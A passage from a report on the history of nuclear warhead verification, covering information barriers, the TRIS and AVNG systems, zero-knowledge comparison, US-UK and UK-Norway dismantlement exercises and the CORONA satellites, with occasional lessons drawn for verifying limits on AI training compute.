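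In the template method, an instrument records the radiation pattern of a reference item, and later items of the same type have to match it. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. The main difficulty is making sure the reference item is real, because if it is a fake, identical fakes will pass. Inspectors could choose it at random from deployed missiles, since a state that deployed dummies would be taking a military risk. Someone also has to store the template between inspections so that the inspector can't read it and the host can't replace it.

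The attribute method looks more useful than the template method for AI chips. Developers rarely repeat a training run exactly, so a template would have little to match, but a limit on total computation could apply to any run.

Both methods work better for plutonium than for highly enriched uranium, whose gamma rays are weak and easily absorbed. Bukharin wrote that no one had found a usable uranium attribute for detectors that only measure the radiation an object emits on its own. Researchers proposed looking for traces of uranium-232, a contaminant from reactors, but some Russian material may not contain any. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Nuclear Materials Identification System, in development since 1984, fires neutrons at the object and records the response. In a blind trial, it distinguished 16 types of weapon and component. According to Yan and Glaser, however, nobody had combined it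 with an information barrier.

### One measurement, from detector to light

An information barrier is the hardware and procedures that turn a secret measurement into a simple pass or fail. Avens, Doyle and Mullen, in *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, describe one that the Los Alamos laboratory showed to Russian officials in August 2000. A measurement goes through six steps:

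1. The host places the object among the detectors and closes the doors. If anyone opens a door after that, a "security watchdog" circuit cuts the power to the whole system.
2. Germanium detectors record gamma rays, and tubes of helium-3 count neutrons.
3. Small, separate computers analyse the readings. For the ratio of plutonium isotopes, the software uses only gamma rays between 630 and 670 kiloelectronvolts, which limits how much secret information it handles.
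4. Another computer compares the results with thresholds in a memory that nobody can rewrite, and produces a yes or no for each attribute.
5. Optical fibres carry the answers out of the shielded cabinet and can't carry anything back in. Each answer can change only once per measurement, so hidden software could not send out secrets by flashing the lights in code.
6. A green or red light comes on for each attribute.

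Finding the mass takes both kinds of detector. The neutron counter mainly measures plutonium-240, which makes up only a small part of weapons-grade plutonium. If there are m grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays give a ratio r of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, then there are m/r grams of plutonium-239. Ignoring other isotopes, the total mass M is

M = m + m/r = m(1 + 1/r)

Suppose the neutron counter finds 230 grams of plutonium-240. If r is 0.07, the object contains about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium and passes a 2-kilogram test. If r is 0.25, as in some reactor plutonium, the same reading means only 1.15 kilograms and the object fails, but the inspector sees none of these numbers in either case.

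*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues) reports tests of a Russian-built system on plutonium of known mass and composition. The system was supposed to indicate its results with lights, and the paper reports that every measurement was correct.

| Test object | Contains plutonium | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
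| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

The failures matter as much as the passes because a machine that always showed green would also get the first row right. A fourth object, with 2 kilograms of plutonium at a ratio of 0.10, was at both thresholds. Kondratov and colleagues do not describe measuring it, so the trial provides little evidence about borderline cases.

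### The Los Alamos demonstration of August 2000

The United States was helping to pay for a storage site at Mayak, in Russia, for up to 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. On 16 August 2000 Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation how an instrument might provide that assurance.

The system tested six attributes. Besides the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio and a mass above 500 grams, it checked that:

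- the plutonium dated from before 1 January 1997
- it was metal and not oxide
- it was symmetrical, with no bank of neutron detectors more than 15 percent from the average of all eight.

The American team first measured two unclassified objects and displayed the full results. It then switched the system to secure mode and measured a real pit from a nuclear weapon. Afterwards the Russians chose one of the unclassified objects to be measured again in secure mode, to see whether the lights would be the same. The system worked as planned, and the visitors could examine it up close.

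Its oxide test still contained an error. The test relied partly on a gamma-ray line at 871 kiloelectronvolts that the designers thought came from oxygen but later learned came from nitrogen. Bukharin notes that every oxide sample measured up to that point had shown the line, so the test had seemed reliable. A successful demonstration on a few objects did not expose the mistake.

Avens and colleagues called the event a proof of concept and expected Russian experts to design a version for Mayak. Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium that it had first converted to unclassified forms. Inspectors could no longer tell whether such material came from warheads, so the instrument no longer had its planned use.

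### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002

The United States, Russia and the IAEA had been working on a related problem since 1996. Their Trilateral Initiative was meant to let the two states place surplus weapons material under permanent IAEA inspection without first spending decades converting it to unclassified forms.

Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, says the parties considered four levels of ambition. They chose the second, under which the IAEA would accept secret objects without trying to establish whether they were warheads or warhead parts. They rejected the third, confirming actual warheads, because they judged the security problems too great. Even complete success would therefore have left warhead confirmation unsolved.

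According to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), the parties examined every measurement method the IAEA used and found that each could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore chose to measure attributes behind an information barrier. A joint technical team began work in December 1997, and its American members demonstrated a first prototype in June 1999.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) reports that some faults in that prototype and the Los Alamos system of 2000 appeared only in secure mode, when the barrier also hid the information that engineers needed to find them. The team spent a lot of time tracking these faults down. It suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a one-way link so that the host could not use the display to tamper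 with the measurement. AI monitoring devices that hide a developer's data would need some similar way to diagnose faults.

By late 2001 the parties were on the ninth draft of the legal agreement and were arranging contracts for a system in Russia. But the Bush administration did not support the political programme that included the initiative, and Shea describes the Putin government as less supportive than its predecessor. A separate agreement on disposing of plutonium had also drawn attention away from the initiative. The parties ended the work in September 2002 and declared it a success.

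Their joint working group was optimistic in reporting that it had found no technical obstacle to inspections. The Russian system did not yet exist, and a year earlier Shea had called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task.

### The Russian system, finished seven years later

Work on the system, known as AVNG, continued after the initiative ended. According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), the United States paid for it and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, built it. *Progress of the AVNG System* (Mayo, Smith and Luke) reported that construction was nearly complete in 2005. VNIIEF demonstrated the whole system in June 2009, ten years after the first American prototype.

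The American observers stayed in a conference room in an open area while the measurements were made elsewhere. They kept in touch by telephone and watched videos of each morning's measurements in the afternoon. To check that the recordings were new, they asked the operators to wave at the camera at particular times and gave them objects that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, to show in that day's video.

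These precautions showed when the Russians had made the video, but not whether the machine was genuine. A rigged system could give correct answers in open mode, where inspectors see the data, and false ones in secure mode. The designers tried to prevent this by keeping the measuring computers separate from the switches that set the mode. Grooves in a container marked it as unclassified and allowed the system to run in open mode. The operators filled in a groove to simulate a secret object, and the system again showed the correct lights. An inspector would still have to establish that the computers had no hidden way of detecting the mode.

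### TRIS, Sandia's template system

In 1988, Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed a system for comparing radiation patterns behind an information barrier. Sandia National Laboratories adopted the method and built the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001.

TRIS has a "red" processor for secret data and a "black" one for talking to the user. A steel plate separates the two, and while secret data are present they exchange only numbered messages from a fixed list. To make a template, the red processor measures a reference item, sorts its gamma rays into 17 bands of energy and subtracts the background. (Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, put the number of bands at 16.)

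The processor signs the template with a private key. It generates this key from two random numbers, one from the host and one from the inspector, so neither party can work out the key alone. The key disappears when the power goes off. On a later visit, TRIS checks the signature before it compares a new item with the template. The comparison is essentially

χ² = (1/17) × Σ (x − t)²/σ²

where x is the new reading in a band, t is the template's value and σ is the expected uncertainty, including normal differences between items of the same type. The sum covers all 17 bands. An item passes if the result is below 4. If every band were off by 1.5 times its uncertainty, the result would be 2.25 and the item would pass. At 2.5 times, the result would be 6.25 and it would fail.

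To authenticate TRIS, an inspector scans the welds on its steel case, which takes about ten minutes. The random crystal pattern in the metal identifies the case, much as scratches identify a metal cap seal. The inspector also enters a number and has the processors calculate a code from it and their own software. The code must match the one from an identical, trusted unit. This test works only if the processors actually calculate the code from the software they are running, so it cannot replace an inspection of the hardware.

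*Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, by Weber, Strother and colleagues, describes weaknesses in the first version. One component that handled the detector's signals was outside the protected case, and a programmable chip held data that the software check did not cover. Sandia completed a second version in 2011, and a third followed by 2024. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, by Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), describes circuit boards turned so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

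Since 1994, staff at Pantex, the American warhead assembly and dismantlement plant, have routinely used an earlier Sandia instrument to confirm which pits are in their containers, but they have not had to satisfy a foreign inspector. Most of the work in later decades went into making a similar measurement acceptable to two parties who distrust each other.

### Zero-knowledge comparison

In *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, Padilla says the central problem is building an electronic information barrier that an inspector can authenticate. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid this problem in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their version never records the secret image, so no barrier is needed to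 hide it.

The inspector sends neutrons through the object to a set of detectors on the other side. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total. Suppose a warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 700 to another. The host preloads them with 700 and 300, and both end at about 1,000. If the host has removed some material and the first detector receives 400 neutrons instead of 300, it ends at 1,100. Random variation at that level is about 32 counts (the square root of 1,000), so an excess of 100 would stand out.

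The host could cheat by choosing preloads to suit a fake. To stop this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors is used on the trusted reference warhead and which on the object under test. A host with one false set would have a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3 percent chance over five rounds.

The detectors can be non-electronic, which leaves inspectors no detector software to authenticate. But the method still needs a genuine reference warhead. It also hides the design only if the inspected warhead matches the reference, so a badly aligned warhead could produce an image that reveals something about its design.

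In 2014 the evidence came from calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), using detectors in which neutrons create visible bubbles. The detectors showed whether two sets of metal cubes were arranged the same way without revealing the arrangement. The experiment supports the principle, but the cubes, unlike a warhead, do not emit radiation of their own.

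### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser kept the electronic information barrier but made it much simpler. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), they described a template device built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers. The processor has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to examine under a microscope. Its designers are also very unlikely to have hidden a flaw in it to defeat a warhead inspection more than 40 years later.

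In 2001, Kouzes and colleagues suggested using older processors. A slow chip is adequate because a template can consist of fewer than 20 numbers. An inspector would still have to make sure the host had not substituted a modern copy. AI developers could not train models on 1970s chips, but a separate monitoring device might use a very simple processor to compare a reading with a limit.

### Why no treaty has used these devices

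None of these devices has been approved for routine treaty use. The table gives the first three milestones for each device and the most demanding objects it has measured.

| Device | First stated concept | Start of funded development | First working prototype | Objects measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos six-attribute system | By 1999 | ? | 2000 | A real weapon component |
| AVNG | By 1999 | 2001–2005 | 2009 | Unclassified plutonium |
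| TRIS | 1988 | 1999 | 2001 | Weapons and components at Pantex |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | By 2014 | ? | 2016 | Metal cubes |
| 6502 device | 2001 | ? | By 2019 | Laboratory sources |

We date the TRIS concept from Brookhaven's proposal and the 6502 device's concept from the general suggestion to use older processors.

The most obvious reason is that the intended uses for these systems disappeared, which better detectors would not have prevented. Sandia developed an attribute system in 1999 for START III, a planned treaty that the United States and Russia never concluded. Mayak stopped needing the Los Alamos instrument, and the Trilateral Initiative ended before AVNG was built.

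Politics may not have been the only obstacle to using these devices. Each was a demonstration unit, and nobody had shown that an inspector could authenticate one well enough to rely on it for years. Other states also worked on confirming warheads. China completed a six-attribute system in 2011, and Britain ran joint programmes with Norway and the United States. Yan and Glaser found no agreed standard for information barriers and proposed that states start by comparing their systems on a shared test object.

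Recent proposals address easier tasks. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) suggests combining American and Russian cryptographic functions so that nobody can later alter states' declarations about their warheads. With Russia opposed to intrusive inspections, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes that states uncover the tips of their missiles while satellites pass overhead. The satellites could count possible warheads, which would set an upper limit on the actual number, but could not distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy.

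## Joint warhead-dismantlement research by the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway

To check that a state has taken a warhead apart, inspectors need a device that recognises warheads, but they also have to enter a weapons plant, follow the warhead through it and make sure that nobody swaps or removes anything on the way. The United States and the United Kingdom have rehearsed this together since 2000. The United Kingdom and Norway began similar work in 2007, but no treaty has yet used the results of either programme.

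Long before either partnership, an American project in the 1960s called CLOUD GAP studied whether inspectors could tell that plutonium or highly enriched uranium had come from a dismantled weapon. It identified two problems that remain today. According to *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), the researchers concluded that the host would almost certainly have to reveal something about the weapon's design, and that tampering with the equipment was a real risk.

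### Measurements on real warheads

In 1998 a British defence review committed the government to developing ways to verify reductions in nuclear weapons. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, finished an 18-month study in 2000. AWE wanted a system that would show that no new warheads were joining the stockpile above an agreed level, and that the warheads sent for dismantlement were genuine and came from the stockpile.

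Cooperation with the United States started that October. A 1958 defence agreement lets the two countries exchange nuclear weapons secrets, so they could test equipment on real warheads. If a method for hiding secrets failed, the information would reach only people allowed to have it. The two governments described the first 15 years of cooperation in a joint report, available from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (2017).

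The first measurements took place in April 2001, six months after the first meeting. Britain was already dismantling warheads, and both countries had detectors available. Plant deduces that the warheads must have come from Chevaline, a system Britain had retired in the 1990s.

| Date and place | Objects measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001, AWE | Warheads and components during dismantlement | Several methods gave useful information |
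| March 2003, AWE | Secret British objects in sealed containers | Background radiation in a working plant needs careful measurement |
| June 2005, Livermore, California | Secret and unclassified American objects | No method confirmed every declared attribute |
| September 2010, Idaho | Unclassified test objects | No method identified every object |
| April 2013 and July 2014, AWE | A realistic mock-up of a warhead | A mass estimate depended heavily on assumptions about the object |

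The Livermore campaign had the most careful design. The teams measured objects without knowing what they were, then received declarations like those a treaty might require. They had to agree on whether the measurements supported each declaration, contradicted it or were inconclusive. The hosts said what the objects were only afterwards.

Combining methods filled many of the gaps, particularly when one method fired neutrons at the object, as Oak Ridge's system does. Firing neutrons can reveal heavily shielded material, but it also exposes staff to radiation, so the equipment needs shielding and an exclusion zone. American and British weapons plants have therefore approved such methods only for limited use.

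Since 2012 the United States, with British help, has been building a library of the radiation that different warheads and components give off. The library would have been useful at the start, because designers need to know what a detector registers from a genuine object.

### Four rehearsals in weapons plants

Alongside the measurements, the two countries practised managed access, which means letting outsiders into a secret site under agreed rules, with escorts, searches and covers over anything they must not see. In May 2002, Americans played foreign inspectors on a first visit to Burghfield, the British plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. Small disagreements grew into mistrust before the teams began to compromise. The British let selected Burghfield staff answer questions directly, and the staff revealed nothing sensitive, though some of the questions were probing.

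In February 2006, British visitors went to Pantex, the American warhead assembly and dismantlement plant, to plan how to verify the removal of 200 plutonium cores from one type of weapon. Pantex staff read out answers written in advance, and the visitors at first wondered whether these people really worked there. The visit went better than its planners expected, but the hosts could not have given the same access to people without security clearance, so foreign inspectors under a real treaty would have seen less.

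In the third rehearsal, at Burghfield in September 2008, inspectors followed two declared warheads through dismantlement. Video surveillance was imaginary, and no electronic information barrier was available, so an American physicist did the barrier's job by hand. The exercise therefore tested the procedures around a barrier but not the device itself. It also showed that inspectors needed written procedures before they arrived and a careful handover between shifts.

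The fourth exercise, completed in November 2011, was the most realistic. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the Americans played a country called Tachonia and the British played one called Avalonia. The two sides spent 18 months negotiating a fictional treaty, choosing equipment and agreeing on procedures. Staff at Burghfield then dismantled a detailed mock-up containing real fissile material and simulated explosives while the Americans monitored them.

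For this research, dismantling a warhead meant separating its fissile material from its high explosives. The warhead enters the dismantlement room in one container, and the separated materials leave in two. An inspector can confirm that one holds fissile material and the other holds explosives, but the host might have kept some of the fissile material. Inspectors could check this directly by measuring whether all of the fissile material is in its container, but the technology for this is not fully developed. Alternatively, they can look for fissile material everywhere outside that container.

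For the exercise, the teams built a "room within a room", a boundary of cameras, sealed panels and radiation detectors around the work. An AI inspector would face a similar difficulty, because finding the declared work on one group of chips does not rule out a second group.

The rehearsal tested a full chain of custody, the unbroken record of where an item has been and who could have reached it. It also exposed the conflict between certification and authentication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* notes that events during the exercise could easily disrupt the participants' confidence, even though they came from two closely allied countries.

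### Why Norway took part

Britain offered in 2005 to work on verification with other states. Early in 2007, officials and scientists from Britain and Norway met to discuss a programme, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and its researchers wanted to find out how such a state could help convince other countries that a nuclear power was disarming. Those countries might not accept the result if only nuclear powers had done the checking.

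The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted both partners in the UK-Norway Initiative. It barred Britain from sharing weapon designs and barred Norway, as a state without nuclear weapons, from receiving help in making them, so Norway also had to limit what it learned. The partners could discuss seals, electronics, inspection procedures and an imaginary weapons plant, but not how a warhead was built or anything else that might help someone make one. They also had to consider whether harmless facts would become sensitive when combined.

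Norway and Britain avoided much of the problem in the first exercises, in December 2008 and June 2009, by reversing roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its last ten Odin bombs, and Britain played Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The exercises took place in Norway, where there were no real weapons secrets to see. A cobalt-60 source, which emits gamma rays, stood in for the bomb's plutonium.

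*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes an inspection that took place over several days in June 2009. Before the work started, the inspectors searched the rooms for hidden radioactive sources and sealed possible exits. They marked each seal with glitter in glue and photographed the random pattern, then later flicked between old and new photographs to look for changes. At four points they used an information barrier to check the container said to hold the plutonium, and got a green light each time. They checked the other containers for radioactivity before letting them leave.

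Comparing the photographs worked well. Several other things did not:

- Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and there were so many that applying and checking them took a long time.
- Vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly.
- Inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff and could make measurements unsupervised.
- Covers hiding secret tools could also have hidden stolen material.

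The inspectors also had no proof that the object was a bomb, a difficulty specialists call the initialization problem. A green light showed only that the declared type of radioactive material was there, and documents about its history could have been false. Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations, although they had only pretended to authenticate the rest of the equipment. Their good relations may have contributed to that confidence. Norway and the United Kingdom warned in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that inspectors can mistake trust in their hosts for confidence in the checks.

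### The exercise of December 2010

In the next exercise, the countries played their real roles. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, hosted inspectors from Norway, which does not. The visit took place at a British site, in a building that was not used for dismantling warheads. The inspectors had to familiarize themselves with a storage area, look at containers and plan how to use seals and a radiation detector. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help.

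The Norwegian inspectors left the visit without a full picture of the site or a workable inspection plan. They had received no building plans, and the hosts described the store so ambiguously that the two teams misunderstood each other about its purpose. The hosts would not discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals or detector would work on them. Fire and explosives rules cut the time available and made it harder for the inspectors to talk to each other.

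The exercise was more successful as research. Norwegian participants told Plant it was a turning point, because they now understood that the security restrictions were genuine. The contrast with 2009 suggests that a helpful host can make weak procedures look adequate. An AI developer that volunteers its data centre for a trial would probably be a helpful host too, so at least one trial should use a host instructed to be difficult.

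The partners concluded that inspectors would probably need several visits before anyone could write the final procedures, and that the host might need approval from its own safety regulators to change how the plant worked. From 2013 they also ran six exercises for students from several countries, partly to study how inspectors gain and lose confidence.

### Building one device together

The information barrier used in 2009 was the first version of a device that Britain and Norway designed jointly. The device went through three main stages.

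1. In 2007–2009, each country built a copy of the same design. The copies had germanium detectors, deleted their data after each result and could recognise cobalt-60.
2. By autumn 2012 the device could measure plutonium and test whether it was weapons grade. The partners tried it at Dounreay, a Scottish nuclear site, on samples of several hundred grams.
3. They then improved the calculation and in 2014 tested it on standard reference samples. The results let them estimate how often it would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory.

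In 2010 the partners also identified a need to measure mass, but their 2015 account describes only the test of composition. They called the device a research tool and said several factors would make it difficult to use in real inspections. The project ended in 2016, when they published the designs, software and test data.

The detector was the easy part, because germanium detectors were already in use and the electronics came from ordinary suppliers. Two copies were working within about two years, but the 2014 version took another five years.

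Much of the extra work arose because the two partners designed the system jointly and had to agree on which data to collect, how to analyse them and how every part of the hardware and software should work. They built the electronic unit from modules so that the inspector could ask for a module to be swapped out and take it away to examine.

The researchers also wrote the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions that the processor follows. They wanted to find out which version an inspector could authenticate more easily. An ordinary product would not need a second version for that purpose.

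Secrecy slowed the work further. Britain could not tell Norway what readings a real warhead would produce, so the team had to develop the detector with substitutes and non-weapon samples. AI engineers have an advantage here because a joint team could test a network tap on openly published AI models, which run on the same kinds of chips as secret ones.

The United States and Britain also came to favour designing equipment together from the start. At a workshop in 2009, their experts compared ways to authenticate equipment and found several less useful than expected. At a second workshop, in 2014, participants reviewed what had worked in the 2011 exercise and favoured this joint approach.

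The two countries had already begun jointly developing the Portal Monitor for Arms Control in 2013. It is a radiation detector for doorways, meant to detect small amounts of fissile material leaving a room. By the time of their 2015 report, they had not yet demonstrated it in a weapons plant.

### LETTERPRESS and the larger partnerships

Later in 2015, Britain hosted the first meeting of a group that added the United States and Sweden to the British-Norwegian partnership. The group became the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. In October 2017 the four countries held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. The Quad's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) says the exercise followed two years of preparation.

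LETTERPRESS covered an earlier stage, from a warhead's removal from a deployed weapon to its delivery for dismantlement. The teams followed warheads through storage and transport, and checked whether the host had declared everything at the site. They also compared the warheads leaving service with those that would remain. Plant thinks this is closer to what the next arms-control treaty might need than the earlier dismantlement exercises were. For realism, the hosts used casings and containers from the WE177, a retired British bomb.

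It was also the first time the United States had done verification research with states that had no nuclear weapons. Benz, Allen and colleagues, who came from the partnership, report in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) that the multinational inspection team succeeded within the exercise and that states with and without nuclear weapons both contributed. Outsiders had little evidence to check this against. Plant noted in 2019 that the partners had not released a detailed report of the kind Britain and Norway had released for their exercises.

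American officials described LETTERPRESS as one of many planned exercises, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). Two years later, Plant thought a repeat was unlikely because it would cost the British programme too much.

The United States initiated a larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which first met in March 2015. Its members include states with and without nuclear weapons. IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* lists working groups on the aims of monitoring, on-site inspections and technical problems, with chairs from countries such as Australia, Poland and Sweden. The British-Norwegian information barrier gave members a concrete example to discuss. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, lists a working paper about the partnership among the documents for a 2024 Non-Proliferation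 Treaty meeting.

By then a treaty that would use this work was no closer. New START could not be extended beyond February 2026, and Morić and Korda judged in late 2025 that an equally thorough replacement was unlikely in the near term. Designers were also still working on how to get each party to trust the measuring system. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, written more than 20 years after the start of the TRIS project, describes this as a major challenge.

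### Slow technology, or no reason to finish

The time from the start of each effort to its most mature result was between 7 and 17 years.

| Work | Start | Most mature result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| British-Norwegian information barrier | 2007 | Tests on reference plutonium, 2014 | 7 |
| US–UK dismantlement research | 2000 | Monitored dismantlement of a mock-up, 2011 | 11 |
| US–UK research and its successors together | 2000 | LETTERPRESS, 2017 | 17 |

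None of these results amounts to approval for use. That milestone should count as "not reached" for both the barrier, after its nine-year project, and the wider research, after 26 years.

One explanation is that the technology is inherently slow to develop. According to the joint report, warheads are complex and safety and security rules in weapons plants are hard to change, which partly supports this explanation. The American weapons laboratories also struggled with authentication, despite having far more experience than the Norwegian team, so a small staff cannot be the whole reason. But the measuring equipment itself was not slow to develop. The first measurements on warheads took six months to arrange, and the first British-Norwegian information barrier took about two years.

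The other explanation is that nobody needed a finished product. No treaty limited Britain's warheads, and Britain had given no sign that one soon would. Plant argues that the research was politically useful in itself, because it let Labour ministers show sceptics in their own party that they were working on disarmament while they kept the weapons. He also says the work with Norway was valuable early on mainly because it was happening. He does not think political usefulness was the only motive.

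A 2010 US policy review called for more verification research, and the 2011 exercise, the library of warhead measurements and the portal monitor all followed within five years. Doyle's complaint, almost five years after the review, that there had been no substantial follow-up therefore goes too far, though it is fairer as a criticism of the scale of the work.

The barrier probably remained a research tool because there was no treaty, which left the designers without a deadline or a specification. Norway and the United Kingdom observed in 2015 that a general-purpose device may not suit a particular treaty, because the treaty determines what inspectors must prove and where they may go. Even with more money, the team could not have known which threshold to use or which building the device had to work in.

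A deadline alone would not have solved the initialization problem or made authentication easy. No joint warhead project has had a deadline, so there is no direct evidence of how much time one would save. It might mainly have led governments to accept a simpler check. The negotiators of New START had a treaty to finish, and they chose a neutron detector that could show only that an object was not nuclear. Negotiators who needed an AI agreement quickly might similarly settle for power meters.

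## The CORONA reconnaissance satellites

In August 1960, an American CORONA satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union in one day than U-2 spy planes had in four years. President Eisenhower had approved the project 30 months earlier. Warhead detectors have taken far longer to develop and are still not used to verify treaties. But no other government had to trust CORONA, because the United States designed, owned and operated it in secret.

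### From launch to mid-air recovery

Kenneth Greer's internal history of the project, which the CIA (1995) declassified, explains how an early mission was supposed to work:

1. A Thor missile carrying a second stage, Agena, took off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and flew south over the Pacific. Agena then put itself into an orbit that passed close to the poles. Because the Earth turned underneath, each pass crossed a different part of the Soviet Union.
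2. Agena used horizon sensors and gas jets to keep the camera pointing at the ground.
3. The camera's lens swept from side to side, so each picture covered a long, narrow strip. A declassification fact sheet, *Corona Facts*, gives the average size as about 16 by 190 km.
4. The exposed film wound into a capsule. On the 17th orbit, about a day after launch, Agena tilted downwards and released it.
5. Small rockets spun the capsule to keep it steady, and a larger one slowed it so that it fell out of orbit. A heat shield protected it on the way down.
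6. A parachute opened near Hawaii, and a transport aircraft caught it with a trailing hook. If the crew missed, the capsule floated until a ship arrived. A plug of salt dissolved after one to three days and sank the capsule, so that nobody else could retrieve it.

Each step left little room for error. The ground passed beneath the camera at about 8 km a second, or 8 metres in a thousandth of a second. The smallest objects visible in the first pictures were roughly that size, so the camera had to compensate for the motion during each exposure. Releasing the capsule one second late would have shifted the landing point by about 8 km.

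### The slow project that came first

RAND began studying satellites in 1946. Its 1954 report, Project Feed Back, convinced many in the US Air Force that a reconnaissance satellite was feasible, according to Drew Ex Machina's *The First Discoverer Missions* (2019). The Air Force paid three companies for further studies in 1955, approved a development plan in July 1956 and gave Lockheed the main contract that October.

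This ambitious project, WS-117L, included satellites for photography, radio interception and infrared detection, in three phases that would continue beyond 1965. One version would scan its film in orbit and transmit the pictures to the ground. By the end of 1957 the project was behind schedule, and newspapers had worked out that it was for spying.

*CORONA*, by the National Reconnaissance Office, which later ran the satellites, says two presidential advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, doubted that existing technology could transmit enough detail. In October 1957, the month the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, their advisory board told Eisenhower that the country needed an interim system that would be ready sooner. In December, Killian, Land and three officials agreed to separate the film-return satellite from WS-117L and make it a crash program. Eisenhower approved this on 7 February 1958.

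The air force then pretended to cancel the film-return satellite. Contractors were furious, and only a few people in the companies learned that the work would restart in secret under the CIA and the air force.

The original plan was a spinning satellite with a short lens. Itek, a company that had grown out of Boston University, offered a longer lens on a steadier platform, which was expected to take sharper pictures but was harder to build. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, proposed on 9 April to develop both, then dropped the spinning version within two days. Eisenhower approved the final proposal that month, and the only written record was reportedly a general's note on the back of an envelope.

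In March the managers had hoped to launch in 1958, but Bissell's April proposal set a deadline of June 1959 for the first launch. The project met it by launching the first camera on 25 June, but didn't get a picture back until almost 14 months later.

### The failures of 1959 and 1960

The public knew the launches as Discoverer, supposedly a scientific programme.

| Launch | Date | Camera on board | What went wrong |
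|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-pad accident | 21 January 1959 | No | Agena's small rockets fired on the ground |
| Discoverer I | 28 February 1959 | No | Sent no signals and probably fell near the South Pole |
| II | 13 April 1959 | No | A programming error released the capsule early, and it fell in the Arctic |
| III | 3 June 1959 | No | Agena fired downwards into the Pacific, killing four mice |
| IV | 25 June 1959 | Yes | Did not reach orbit |
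| V | August 1959 | Yes | The camera failed, and the capsule went into a higher orbit |
| VI | August 1959 | Yes | The camera and the braking rocket failed |
| VII | 7 November 1959 | Yes | Did not reach orbit |
| VIII | 20 November 1959 | Yes | The camera failed, and the parachute did not open |
| IX | 4 February 1960 | Yes | Did not reach orbit |
| X | February 1960 | Yes | The Thor went off course, and safety officers destroyed it |
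| XI | 15 April 1960 | Yes | The camera worked, but the spin rockets failed and the capsule was lost |
| XII | 29 June 1960 | No | Did not reach orbit |

Because no satellite came back, engineers had to work out each cause from radio signals. As Bissell later put it, another failure showed that they had guessed wrong. Four problems kept recurring, and each had a fairly simple remedy:

- An error of little more than one degree in Agena's direction could bring the satellite down before it had completed an orbit. Engineers made the vehicle lighter, reportedly in part by attacking surplus metal with tin snips. A more powerful Agena followed later.
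- The acetate film tore in the vacuum of space and jammed the camera. Eastman Kodak replaced it with polyester film, which worked on Discoverer XI.
- The satellite's internal temperature varied too much. To save weight it had no active heating or cooling, so engineers changed the paint on its skin.
- The rockets that spun the capsule tended to explode. Engineers replaced them with jets of cold gas.

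Discoverer XIII, launched on 10 August 1960, carried instruments and an American flag but no camera. Its capsule came down about 330 nautical miles from Hawaii, out of reach of the waiting aircraft, and a ship's crew recovered it from the sea. The capsule was the first object anyone had recovered from orbit.

Discoverer XIV followed on 18 August with a camera and film. It nearly tumbled out of control during its first few orbits, then steadied. The next day an aircraft caught the capsule on its third pass, while three others in the main recovery zone chased the wrong radar signal. The film showed 64 Soviet airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites.

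### Why the counts differ

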